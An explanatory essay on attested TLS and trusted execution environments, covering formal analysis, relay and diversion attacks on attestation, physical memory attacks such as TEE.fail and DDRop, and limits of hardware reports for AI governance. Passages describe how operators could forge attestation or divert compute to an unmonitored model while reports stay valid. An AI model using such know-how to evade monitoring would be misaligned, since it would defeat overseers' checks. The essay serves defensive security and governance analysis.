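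Seven people, including the one who wrote the first scheme, designed the 2019 scheme. They used a formal security model, and Mitchell accepts that their mathematics may be correct. But the proof covers only participants who are "honest but curious", meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn from what they see. Authentication is meant to stop impostors, and this threat model excludes impostors who send false messages.

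Neither paper specifies how far members can trust the broadcast channel, so the designers could reply that they had a more trustworthy one in mind. Mitchell answers that a completely trustworthy channel would make the protocol unnecessary. He seems right, because members who could be sure who sent every message would already know who was there.

Mitchell partly blames hurried peer review, and mentions a journal that gives its referees one week. His own paper supports the point, because the version published in the conference proceedings misdescribed the 2019 scheme, and he had to correct both the description and the attack.

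### From a design to running code

A proof about a design also does not show that programmers have built that design. Cremers and colleagues give the example of Kr00k, a flaw that made some Wi-Fi chips keep sending data after a device had disconnected. The standard did not call for this, so the flaw does not contradict their proof, but owners of those chips were still exposed.

Key reinstallation was most severe on Android 6 because of a similar problem in software. The programmers had apparently followed a suggestion in the standard to erase the key from memory after first installing it. When message 3 arrived again, the phone installed the all-zero key left in memory, which anyone could guess.

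TLS software has had comparable faults, where the code did not carry out a check that the design implied. Garcia and Modesti (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Formal Methods*, cite Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL library that leaked sensitive data from memory, and a fault in the GnuTLS library that could make a server use the wrong data as an encryption key.

One remedy is to generate the program from the verified model, as Garcia and Modesti's software does for Java. Arquint, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Sound Verification of Security Protocols*, object that many such generators have no proof of correctness, and that the approach is of little use for existing programs. They instead translate a Tamarin model into a specification for each role, which sets out the messages a program may send and receive, and in what order. A second tool then checks existing source code against the specification.

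The guarantee takes the form of two inclusions. A trace is a record of the protocol events in one possible run. If $C$ is the code, $M$ the model and $\Phi$ the set of traces that satisfy a security property, then

$$\mathrm{Traces}(C) \subseteq \mathrm{Traces}(M) \subseteq \Phi$$

The code checker establishes the first inclusion and Tamarin the second, and together they show that the code has the property. Analysts have to prove the model secure only once and can then check several programs against it. Arquint and colleagues applied this method to a substantial part of the official Go version of WireGuard, a widely used program for private network connections.

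This method might have exposed the omission in the 2005 model. A Wi-Fi client that follows the standard answers a repeated message 3 with another message 4, but the model allows each step to happen only once. The code check would have failed, and someone would have had to investigate the mismatch.

The guarantee is still relative to the model, however, so if $\Phi$ leaves out an important property, the verified code may lack it too. Arquint and colleagues also need assumptions about how the bytes in a real message correspond to the idealised terms in the model. Because their traces record events but not how long each one took, a program that leaks a secret through its timing could still pass verification.

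### The case for formal analysis: TLS 1.3

Defenders of formal analysis can point out that for over a decade researchers found no attack on the four-way handshake except password guessing, which WPA2's design cannot prevent. Once Cremers and colleagues added the missing steps, their tool reproduced the known attacks and ruled out a much larger class of them. These results show that the 2005 model was incomplete, but they give little reason to doubt formal analysis itself.

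Their best example is TLS 1.3, the current version of TLS. Earlier versions had gone through a long series of attacks and patches. Researchers began analyzing version 1.3 while the Internet Engineering Task Force was still drafting it, before its publication in 2018. Garcia and Modesti cite several independent verifications, and Arquint and colleagues list TLS 1.3 among the protocols in which analysts using Tamarin found weaknesses or verified improvements. Fixing a flaw in a draft means changing a few paragraphs, whereas fixing the WPA2 flaw required updates to devices all over the world.

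These proofs cover the TLS 1.3 specification. They do not rule out implementation bugs like Heartbleed, and they do not automatically extend to versions of TLS with added attestation.

According to Cremers and colleagues, the design of TLS 1.3 is also relatively friendly to analysis, while in WPA2 several mechanisms share counters and affect one another in ways that are hard to predict. They suspect this is why nobody had produced a detailed analysis of WPA2 before theirs, which came fifteen years after the first proof.

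## Attested TLS: true evidence about the wrong machine

The proofs about TLS 1.3 concern whether a client can verify which server it has reached. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate in which an authority vouches that a certain public key belongs to the bank. The server then signs the exchange with the matching private key. The client cannot determine from this what software the server runs. Attested TLS adds a report from the server's hardware, so that the client can check the software before sending anything confidential. Some AI services use it to back a promise that even the operator cannot read users' data. Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features on WhatsApp messages, is one example.

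Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to an AI service that runs in a TEE. It receives a report with the right measurement, a valid signature and the nonce it sent, and then sends the records over an encrypted connection. The report shows that a genuine machine with the approved software answered recently, but the hospital also needs to know that this machine is at the other end of the connection. If nothing binds the report to the connection, the report may describe one machine while the records go to another, and the encryption protects them only in transit.

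### Before, during or after the handshake

A TLS 1.3 handshake begins with a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Client and server each pick a secret number, send the other a public value computed from it, and combine their own secret with the value they receive. Both arrive at the same shared secret, $g^{xy}$, which an eavesdropper cannot compute from the public values. The server then sends its certificate and a signature. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, set out how the two sides derive their keys along the way. In simplified form:

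$$k_h = f(g^{xy}, T_1), \qquad k_a = f'(g^{xy}, T_2)$$

Here $f$ and $f'$ are key derivation functions. $T_1$ is the record of all messages up to the server's first reply, and $T_2$ continues through the certificate to the end of the server's part of the handshake. The key $k_h$ encrypts the rest of the handshake, and $k_a$ encrypts the application traffic, the data the connection exists to carry.

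The server's hardware can sign the report before, during or after this exchange:

| Time of signing | Changes to TLS itself | Main drawback | Attacks known in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | None | The report may be old, and the way servers get certificates has to change | Replay, diversion |
| During the handshake | Extensive | Everyone's TLS software has to change | Diversion, relay |
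| After the handshake | None | The client waits for an extra round of messages | None |

"None" in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks because Muhammad Usama Sardar, the TU Dresden researcher who led the work behind the table, is also an author of the main proposal for attestation after the handshake. Sardar also wrote, in an abstract for an April 2026 talk, that the formal analysis of that proposal was still under way.

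### Diversion to another genuine server

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, AsiaCCS 2026), the first of two formal analyses, examined Intel's RA-TLS and a draft called TLS-a. RA-TLS prepares its evidence before the handshake, while TLS-a produces it during the handshake and so can include a fresh nonce. In both protocols, the server sends its hardware report in place of the usual certificate and signs the handshake with a temporary key. The client therefore learns what software the server runs but no longer whose server it is.

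Researchers found that an attacker can divert an attested TLS connection to any server in the world that runs the same software in a TEE. The protocols don't name the party at the other end of the connection, as Lowe's revision of Needham–Schroeder does.

Diversion is harmless only if every copy of the software protects the data equally well, which requires every machine running it to be intact. Sardar and colleagues point out that an attacker who compromises a single TEE anywhere could use it against all connections of this kind. A client would then depend on the least secure machine that runs the software, even if it has never heard of the machine's owner. A regulator has a more basic problem, because it wants to know what a particular lab's servers run, and this kind of evidence shows only that some server runs the approved program.

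### Relay and the three levels of binding

The second analysis, by Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet, was a paper for the ESORICS conference in September 2026. They examined the version of the handshake-time protocol already repaired against diversion, so anything they found would be a separate problem. The tool was again ProVerif, but this time they checked whether the evidence belongs to the same connection as the keys. If it does not, a relay is possible, in which the client accepts genuine evidence from one machine while its connection ends at another. The second machine does not need any protected hardware.

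Sardar and his colleagues defined three levels of binding and proved that each level implies the one below it. At level 1, the evidence corresponds to the shared secret $g^{xy}$ from the connection's Diffie–Hellman exchange. At level 2 it corresponds to the key $k_h$, which protects the handshake, and at level 3 to $k_a$, which protects the data. The hospital needs level 3 because $k_a$ protects its records in transit.

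Designers have put different things into the extra bytes that the hardware signs. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. It is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and that expires after six months unless renewed. It therefore gives its ten authors' position, and the IETF has not endorsed it.

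| What the report contains | Highest level reached |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | None |
| A separate nonce for attestation | None |
| The server's temporary public key | None |
| Attestation nonce and public key | None |
| Early exporter, a value derived from the client's first message | Level 1 |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | Level 1 |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | Level 1 |
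| The researchers' own proposal | Level 2 |

The findings in the middle of this table have changed. In a message first posted in March 2026, Sardar (2026) wrote that all seven existing designs failed to reach even level 1. By September, he and his co-authors said that the three designs with an early exporter did reach it. The correction makes little difference in practice, because none of the products they examined used an early exporter.

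Level 3 is hard to reach because of a circular dependency. If the server sends the report during the handshake, the report becomes part of $T_2$, and $k_a$ depends on $T_2$. The hardware would have to sign a value derived from a key that does not exist until after the report does. Sardar and colleagues conclude that handshake-time attestation alone "may not" achieve level 3, and an earlier version of their draft adds "without additional assumptions". They have shown that seven designs fail but have not proved that every possible design must, though the circularity makes their suspicion plausible.

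### How much depends on one key

The most common design puts a nonce and the server's temporary public key into the report. The hardware signs the report, and the server authenticates itself in the handshake with the matching private key. If the private key never leaves the TEE, only the genuine server can do this.

The binding depends on that condition. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, an attacker must first extract the key. Ways to do this include physical access to the server, side channels, and transient execution attacks, which exploit work that a processor does ahead of time and then discards. The abstract of the Internet-Draft describes failure "even without physical access" but leaves out the condition about the key. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who reads only the abstract would probably think the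 attack is easier than it is.

The missing binding can matter because an attacker may learn a private key without being able to read the rest of protected memory. The key is only a few dozen bytes long, and software may leak it by mistake, or someone may have supplied it from outside the TEE. In some scenarios, though, a vendor could fairly object that the missing binding adds little risk, since anyone able to read the key in protected memory can probably read the client's data there too.

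Poor random numbers could also expose a private key. Sardar and colleagues cite a fault in some AMD processors that returned insufficiently random values while reporting success. A key made from such values might be predictable, so an attacker would not need to extract it. The researchers do not claim that this happened in any attested TLS product. Their point is that AMD's firmware signs the added bytes without interpreting them. A valid report can therefore contain the digest of a public key without showing how the software made the private key or who else has a copy.

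### From disclosure to September 2026

According to the timeline in the draft, the researchers first reported the flaw to a vendor on 7 October 2025 and received an acknowledgement on 14 December. They informed the IETF in January. On 27 February 2026, the makers of Cocos AI, a platform on which several parties can run AI computations on confidential data, publicly acknowledged the problem. They published an advisory on 23 March, and three days later the flaw entered the international catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10.

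The entry covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. Its makers had completely redesigned their attested TLS in version 0.7.0, but the weakness survived because it lay in the architecture, and no patch existed when the entry appeared. Sardar and colleagues apply the same finding to other products:

| Product | What the evidence was tied to | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI, up to version 0.8.2 | Nonce and server's public key | Replaced by a new design in version 0.9.0 |
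| Sample code of the Confidential Computing Consortium | Nonce and server's public key | Declared vulnerable and archived in July |
| Privasys | A challenge from the client, but not the session | Moved to attestation after the handshake |
| Edgeless Systems Contrast | Nonce and server's public key | Still vulnerable, according to Sardar and colleagues |
| Meta's Private Processing | At first the client's TLS nonce, later a nonce and the server's public key | Still vulnerable, according to Sardar and colleagues |

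Edgeless Systems published an advisory on 29 July confirming that its product was vulnerable to relay attacks. The timeline contains no acknowledgement from Meta. Version 21 of the draft, dated 5 September, still listed Meta's system under the TLS nonce. Version 28, from later that month, lists an updated specification under nonce and public key. The change is an improvement, because the evidence now covers the server's key, but neither design reaches any level of binding.

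The authors of TLS-a's successor drafts withdrew their latest version on 23 July, a day after the consortium archived its code.

The draft points out that Heartbleed, the OpenSSL bug, had the same severity score of 7.5. But anyone on the internet could exploit Heartbleed, whereas the scoring details in OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) specify local access and high attack complexity. The newer bug scores high because of how much an attacker gains, even though the attack is difficult.

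The draft also lists 14 published entries against handshake-time attestation, but three of them (the CVE, its European counterpart and the first Cocos AI advisory) describe the same flaw. Another describes a missing check in Cocos AI's code that could let the software accept evidence with an empty binding field. The highest-scoring entry, from Edgeless Systems, is about policies that failed to detect substituted software images. These are real product faults, but they don't show that the handshake is the wrong time for attestation. The draft similarly says that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security "has attested to" the vulnerability, but the statement it quotes is about digital sovereignty and does not mention the vulnerability.

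### The promise of 2024

Two years earlier, Sardar had recommended attestation during the handshake, the approach he now calls harmful. His abstract for the Linux Plumbers Conference, *Attested TLS and Formalization* (Sardar, 2024), compared the same three options of attesting before, during or after the handshake. His preliminary analysis suggested that evidence from before the handshake might be open to replay and relay, and he thought that attestation afterwards was slow. He described attestation during the handshake as "offering high security via formal verification" and low latency. He hoped that all applications would replace ordinary TLS with attested TLS.

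The abstract also describes the verification as ongoing and names no property that anyone had verified, so the phrase expressed an expectation, not a result. An engineer choosing a protocol in 2024 could reasonably have read the phrase as a finding, and the project's partners included Arm, Siemens and Huawei. Sardar deserves credit for publishing two analyses that contradicted his own recommendation.

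The first of those analyses did not find the relay problem either. Sardar and colleagues acknowledge this, and present it as proof of what the second one added. Both analyses used ProVerif on nearly the same protocol, but the researchers checked a different property in the second. The security firm Trail of Bits also missed the relay problem in a thorough review of Meta's system, and one of its engineers confirmed that the review had not used formal methods. Sardar takes this as showing the value of formal methods in such reviews. He is probably right, but a formal analysis that checked only for diversion would have missed the problem too.

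### Replies from vendors

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) accepts the finding but rejects the conclusion that some news reports drew from it. Van Lare, a vice-president at Anjuna, which sells software for protected hardware, argues that the processors still isolate data and their reports are still genuine. He says the failure was in one way of joining a report to a connection.

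He has a point about the coverage, since SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) treats remote attestation and attested TLS as the same thing and confuses diversion with relay. But the hospital wanted assurance about where its records would go, which an intact chip alone does not provide.

Van Lare recommends checking each machine first, giving a shared secret only to those that pass, and building the connection from that secret. An impostor without the secret could not take part. But the secret has to reach the same machine that the report describes, so the binding problem returns at an earlier stage. The secret must also never leak, and Cocos AI's old design relied on the same kind of assumption. Van Lare cites no formal analysis of this approach, which his company sells.

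Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, the makers of Cocos AI, wrote in *TLS and TEEs* that their protocol was secure if the private key stayed in the TEE, but acknowledged that a careful design should not depend entirely on that. They defended the protocol on the grounds that an attacker still could not forge a report and that every connection used a new key.

They then changed the design. In version 0.9.0, client and server first complete an ordinary handshake. Both then use the TLS exporter, a function that derives a new value from the secrets of that particular connection, and the server's hardware signs

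$$b = H(\text{public key} \,\|\, \mathrm{Exporter}(\text{label}, \text{nonce}))$$

where $H$ is a hash function and the label marks what the value is for. The client computes $b$ for its own connection and compares. Someone who has stolen the server's private key still cannot make evidence from one connection match another, because the exported values differ.

In *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Oina and Miladinovic claim level 2 for this design and say they are still investigating level 3. The repair looks sound in principle. But they call the product "formally bound" without citing a formal analysis of the new version. The earlier post had promised such an analysis before any new binding went into use.

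### The case for keeping attestation in the handshake

Yaron Sheffer, Thomas Fossati and three other engineers are still working on attestation during the handshake, in a successor to the withdrawn draft. They have changed what the evidence contains and added a second round of attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues argue that the new binding still includes no secret shared by the client and server, and say they have both symbolic and computational proofs of insecurity. Their objections refer to version 06 and earlier, and version 07 appeared on 20 September 2026.

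Attesting during the handshake saves time by avoiding an extra exchange of messages, and it lets the client refuse a bad server before any application data flows. Miladinovic and colleagues note that with attestation afterwards, the first data might go out before the check is complete. Sardar and colleagues answer that an application can attest immediately after connecting and send no data until the check is done. They add that long connections need repeated checks in any case, and that they know of no security property that attestation during the handshake has and attestation afterwards lacks. Their argument seems strong on security, but it does not address the delay from the extra exchange.

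The delay matters to some operators. Flashbots, a company that builds infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain, had abandoned Edgeless Systems' protocol and tied evidence to the TLS session instead, because this is more secure. Flashbots' *Attested TLS Protocol Redesign for Scale and Performance* explains why session binding turned out to work poorly for large systems. The alternative is to bind the evidence to an identity, such as a key, and authenticate that identity on each connection. But according to Flashbots' *The Evolution of Remote Attested TLS*, a client that has seen a website's certificate in a valid attestation cannot treat later connections to the same site as attested, because one domain can have several certificates.

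The two camps overlap. Tirumaleswar Reddy co-wrote the handshake-time draft, but the IETF's *SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) Working Group Agenda* lists him and Sardar as joint presenters of the rival proposal at an IETF meeting in March 2026. *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture* (2026), a general framework Reddy wrote with Fossati and two others, treats the time of attestation as a choice among several patterns.

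### Formal analysis in a working group's charter

The IETF set up the Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group to standardize attested TLS. Under its charter (IETF, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*), the group "will engage with the research community" on formal analysis while it writes the specification. Sardar (2026), who argued for creating the group, calls it the first in the IETF's history with formal analysis in its charter.

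The group was already meeting in November 2025, months before the CVE, so the charter cannot be a response to it. Sardar had shown the diversion problem by then. The commitment is also fairly weak, because it obliges the group to work with researchers but does not require a finished proof before publication or specify what the proof must establish. Still, starting the analysis while the text was still a draft worked well for TLS 1.3.

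The charter also bars the group from changing TLS's existing messages or how it derives keys, though the group may add extensions. This appears to exclude the researchers' level 2 proposal, which changes the message that carries the server's signature. The charter doesn't exclude attestation during the handshake. When participants raised this in November, the responsible area director, Paul Wouters, told them to choose the best solution and said that "nothing is excluded at this point", according to the minutes in IETF's *SEAT*.

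By late September 2026 the group had adopted only one document, on security goals and use cases, and had not chosen between the competing protocols. Settling the goals first is sensible, because the dispute over attested TLS would have been shorter if its designers had agreed early on which key the evidence must match.

### Evidence about an agent and control over it

Some IETF participants who want attested TLS work on AI agents, which are programs that act for a user and exchange messages with other agents. An agent might require a hardware report before it sends another agent a password or a payment. On 5 September, Sardar and colleagues' draft contained one sentence of advice on this, that attestation during the handshake does agents more harm than good.

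Later that month, Sardar and colleagues replaced it with a distinction between attestation and governability. Attestation can provide evidence about an agent's technical state. Governability also depends on whether the agent's identity and permissions still fit the task, whether someone can be held responsible for what it does, and whether people can still intervene. They therefore recommend treating a successful attestation as one input into governance, not as sufficient evidence that an agent is under effective control.

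They write that their findings reinforce this distinction, because even the binding between evidence and session can fail. A stronger argument is that the distinction matters even when the binding works. Suppose a company's purchasing agent runs exactly the approved software, with level 3 binding on every connection, but someone has mistakenly given it authority to spend ten times its intended budget. Its reports would be valid and would describe the right machine. A supplier that checked them would have no reason to refuse the order, and they would not show whether anyone at the company could still cancel it.

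## Hardware attestation when the operator owns the machine

The repairs to attested TLS all assume that only genuine hardware can sign a hardware report. Chipmakers vouch for that assumption when attackers can reach a server only through its software, but not when attackers can open the server and tamper with its circuits. That may be enough for a hospital that rents a cloud server, since strangers rarely get near the machine. A regulator has more reason to worry if the company it is checking owns the servers.

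### What the chips promise

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Normally the hypervisor, the program that creates and manages virtual machines, can read all their memory. Under TDX or SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts a protected machine's memory with a key that no software can read, and it signs a report on what the machine loaded at launch.

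Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that developers no longer need to write special software for this, as they did for SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting single programs. Intel plans to retire SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) says TDX protects a virtual machine from the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the cloud administrator. Google, which reviewed TDX 1.5, adds the server's startup firmware and other virtual machines to the list. TDX does not guarantee availability, because whoever controls the host can refuse to run a protected virtual machine. An operator can therefore always stop sending reports, and a regulator should decide in advance how to treat missing ones.

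Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks from their threat models, but their promotional material can give a different impression. AMD's *SEV-SNP Overview* recommends the technology for "any scenario where the hosting environment cannot be trusted", which a reader could easily take to include hosts with physical access to the machine. Intel (2026) advertises "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI workloads in its platform security report. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a guide to AI security, goes further and repeats a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". That vendor is a digital asset custodian, and the companies that make the chips do not make this claim.

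### Secrecy without freshness

The encryption of a server's memory has the general form

$$c = E_K(a, m)$$

where $m$ is the data, $a$ the address in memory, $K$ the secret key and $c$ the encrypted result. Someone who reads $c$ without the key should not learn $m$. But $c$ doesn't depend on when the processor wrote it. If an old value is still at address $a$, it decrypts as correctly as the newest one would.

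Memory freshness means the processor always reads back what it last wrote. A regulator's nonce does not ensure this, because the hardware can build and sign a new report from old data in memory.

Intel offers an optional mode with an extra check. For each small block of memory, the processor stores a tag of 28 or 29 bits (Intel's paper gives both figures), which in simplified form is

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_{K'}(c, a, o)$$

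Here MAC is a function that only the holder of the key $K'$ can compute, and $o$ marks whether the block belongs to a protected machine. The tag exposes data that someone has altered or moved from another address. Its inputs include no counter or time, though, so a matching tag doesn't show that the data are current. The tag also takes up space that the server would otherwise use to correct memory errors, which gives operators a reason to leave the mode off.

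To guarantee freshness, the processor would have to track the latest version of every memory block and protect that record too. The original SGX did this for a small region of memory. TDX and SEV-SNP, which have to cover the much larger memory of a cloud server, do not guarantee freshness. SEV-SNP does prevent a hypervisor from putting old data back into a protected machine's memory, but it does not prevent someone with access to the circuit board from doing so.

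### Why a GPU's report depends on the processor

Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, available on H100 and later chips, gives each GPU its own identity key and lets it sign its own report. An ordinary processor still starts the program and passes data to the GPU.

In a typical design, a protected virtual machine on that processor requests the GPU's report, checks it and sets up an encrypted link to the GPU. It then adds the result to its own report, which the processor signs. The user learns from the processor's report that this particular GPU is doing the work. If someone can forge the processor's report, a genuine GPU report no longer shows that the user's model runs on that GPU, or that it runs under protection at all.

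The TPU 8tx, Google's first confidential version of its own AI chip, similarly depends on another company's processor. Google announced it in November 2026 with AMD host processors, although Google also makes its own processors. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, AMD's technology checks each accelerator's identity and configuration before giving it access to protected memory. A customer who trusts Google's chip therefore has to trust AMD's too.

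### Two results and the chipmakers' replies

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, they showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract keys from servers using TDX or SEV-SNP, and run AI workloads unprotected while the attestation still looked valid.

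The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google showed that an attacker could exploit the lack of memory freshness to make an untrustworthy virtual machine pass as an approved one. The attacker needs brief physical access, control of the server's software and equipment costing under $200.

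Intel and AMD did not dispute the TEE.fail attack. Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). NVIDIA also acknowledged the issue, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. DDRop also needs physical access, so the same exclusion would cover it.

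AMD had already given this answer to another group in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns a different physical attack that is also outside the threat model, but AMD released firmware updates for it in December 2025. The exclusion limits what AMD promises, but AMD can still choose to fix more.

An update probably can't fix TEE.fail. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by someone who works at Ritual, a company building a blockchain on TEEs, explains that no update can repair the memory encryption in existing processors, so the weakness will remain as long as those processors are in use. Several blockchain networks had let anyone with a valid hardware report run one of their machines. After TEE.fail and a related result, every network that published a response either already had other controls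 on who could join or added them.

Gloria Z is more optimistic and calls the security problems of TEEs "numerous and fixable". They may be fixable in future designs, but that is less help to a regulator who has to judge reports from servers a developer has already bought.

### Testing the exclusion

The two companies' advisories state the exclusion without defending it. Defending it would require arguing that the building keeps attackers out, that its owner has nothing to gain from an attack, and that anyone who tried one would probably be caught.

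All three assumptions are reasonable for a customer of a large cloud company. According to the essay from Ritual, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical control. The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential computing before moving to Apple, saying "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business". On this view, protected hardware mainly makes it too expensive to force a provider to disclose customers' data.

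A cloud provider's guards can protect a customer only if the machine is in the provider's building, and an attestation report may not show that it is. When the essay appeared, a TDX or SEV-SNP report from Google's cloud contained nothing that tied the machine to a Google building. Google publishes the firmware these machines load, so someone running it in a basement would get a report that looked the same.

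In announcing an earlier physical attack from 2025, KU Leuven named data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to a server, and stated that the attack leaves no trace. The Ritual essay calls physical attacks "loud", because several people would have to know about them. Both can be right, because people may know about an attack that left no trace on the machine. An inspector who arrives a month later would therefore do better to interview the staff than to examine the circuit boards.

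The argument is much weaker for an AI developer that runs its own data centre. The guards work for the developer, which is the party under suspicion, so they keep other people out but let its technicians spend as long as they like with a server. The developer may also gain a great deal from a false report, for example if the report lets it keep selling a model that failed a safety test. It still has reason to fear whistleblowers, because its staff could go to the press or the regulator. This is the strongest remaining part of the argument, but it depends on the staff rather than the chip.

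Many developers rent their servers, so a cloud company controls the building that houses them. This helps less if the cloud company has invested in the developer, as several of the largest have, than if it is independent.

The argument mostly fails when the party being checked is a state. A state can keep the work secret by law, and Gloria Z adds that it may have influence over chipmakers and access to the data centre before any inspector arrives. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles. It rates none of the mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. TEE attestation is rated adequate in two of the twelve cases, partly adequate in six and inadequate in one, and does not apply to the other three. These are one researcher's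 judgements, but it is hard to see how hardware could earn a better rating against a state when its makers do not claim to protect against physical attacks.

### Four parties to trust

The operator is only one of the parties on whom a hardware report depends.

| Party | What a regulator trusts it to do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Certify only keys that belong to genuine chips | Anyone able to certify a key could sign reports for any software, without having the chip |
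| Firmware author | Write sound firmware and keep it sound | A flaw or a later update could remove a protection |
| Data-centre operator | Prevent tampering, including by its own staff | Someone with physical access could obtain false reports |
| Supply chain | Deliver chips and boards that match the design | Outsiders can check very little of how factories make them |

The chipmaker often writes the firmware too, but the chip and the firmware can fail separately. In August 2026, Intel (2026) issued a high-severity advisory announcing firmware updates for flaws in the TDX module, the software that manages protected virtual machines. One flaw could let an attacker with privileged software access gain further privileges and read information. The threat model covers these attacks, and Intel fixed the flaws, but a verifier still has to reject reports from machines that haven't installed the fix.

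Firmware updates can also weaken security. *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June 2026 that an AMD firmware update had silently turned off memory encryption on consumer Ryzen processors, and that AMD would not say why. No attestation became false, because these were not server chips and the feature was not SEV-SNP. But the owners had not asked for the change, and whoever writes a server's firmware has the same kind of power over that server.

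Outside reviews reduce the need for trust but don't remove it. Google's review of TDX excluded attacks that leak memory access patterns, and the reviewers did not have the source code for one component.

Gloria Z thinks it would probably be unacceptable for an international agreement to rely only on chipmakers based in the same country. If that country is also a party to the agreement, its government could put pressure on the company that certifies the keys. The Ritual essay describes, as speculation, the US government obtaining chip keys from Intel or AMD with a national security letter, a demand for records that forbids the recipient to disclose it. It is doubtful that these letters could be used to obtain such keys, but other governments have other powers, and a treaty partner would probably not want to depend on whether a government can get the keys.

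### Why use TEEs for oversight at all?

The best argument for TEEs is that they could let an auditor check how an AI service handles requests without reading the requests. A law might require a provider to pass every request through a safety filter and record how much computing power it uses. The provider could show compliance by keeping readable copies of every conversation for inspectors, but that would amount to mass surveillance.

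Gloria Z proposes checking the process instead. The provider runs the model, the filter and the record-keeping together in a protected virtual machine. An auditor reads the code once, then checks that the provider's machines report a measurement that matches that code. The filter can pass suspicious conversations to another protected system with its own privacy rules, and neither the provider nor the auditor has to link a user's identity to what they wrote. Citizens could use the same method to check that a government is not using an AI service to spy on them.

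Commercial demand helps too. A company that wants to sell private AI already has to solve many of an auditor's problems, because a user's app checks the hardware report much as an auditor would. The regulator could build on work the industry has paid for. But as Gloria Z acknowledges, a private AI service only has to withstand a dishonest employee or a company cutting corners. Making it robust against a determined state would cost more without bringing in many more customers.

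Some of these services are already in production, though large developers' main products mostly lack them:

| Provider | Attested inference in 2026 | Date of information |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Yes, in its private AI service | June |
| Meta | Yes, for AI features in WhatsApp | June |
| Google | Yes in its private AI service, but not through Vertex AI, its platform for developers | June and May |
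| Tinfoil | Yes | June |
| Amazon | Rents out isolated environments, but does not offer attested inference through Bedrock, its AI platform | May |
| Anthropic | None documented | May |
| OpenAI | None documented | May |

The June entries come from Gloria Z, and the May entries from documentation that Ansari saved on May 22. Both sources cover Google, but they describe different products. "Yes" in the table means only that a user can obtain a hardware report. Meta's system, for example, has a "Yes", although Sardar and colleagues still considered it vulnerable to relay attacks in September.

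Ansari rates attested inference as "near-term", roughly two to three years away from use in governance, and attributes the delay to product decisions, not missing technology. That seems right for a developer that rents its machines and has little reason to cheat. But some of the technology needed to guard against a developer that might tamper with its own servers is still missing.

A protected machine can also be entirely honest while something else runs next to it. Nothing stops the hypervisor from starting another virtual machine with a different model and no filter, and neither machine can see the other. Gloria Z gives a rough calculation for a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing $10^{15}$ operations a second. If the operator diverts 1 per cent of this capacity, the time needed to reach $10^{24}$ operations, a strict threshold in one proposed treaty, is

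$$\frac{10^{24}}{0.01 \times 10^{4} \times 10^{15}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}$$

or a little under four months. Every report from the other 99 per cent could be valid throughout. Accounting for the missing share requires evidence about whole chips and buildings, which TEEs were not designed to provide.

### Proving where a machine is

The Ritual essay argues that today's attestation reports do not show who has custody of a machine or whether it is protected from tampering. It calls for a signed statement covering both to accompany every report.

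Amazon and Microsoft already provide something similar. Amazon signs the reports from its Nitro system, but Nitro does not encrypt memory, so it does not protect against an Amazon insider with physical access. Microsoft adds a certificate showing that the machine runs in its cloud. Intel has published a more general scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which any data-centre operator can sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. The scheme is voluntary. According to the essay, its tools had not yet been released, and AMD had announced no equivalent for SEV-SNP.

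A signed statement of who controls a server would solve the problem for a cloud customer who worries that the machine is in someone's basement. It would do much less for a regulator who worries about the developer having custody of the servers, because the developer could truthfully sign that it does.

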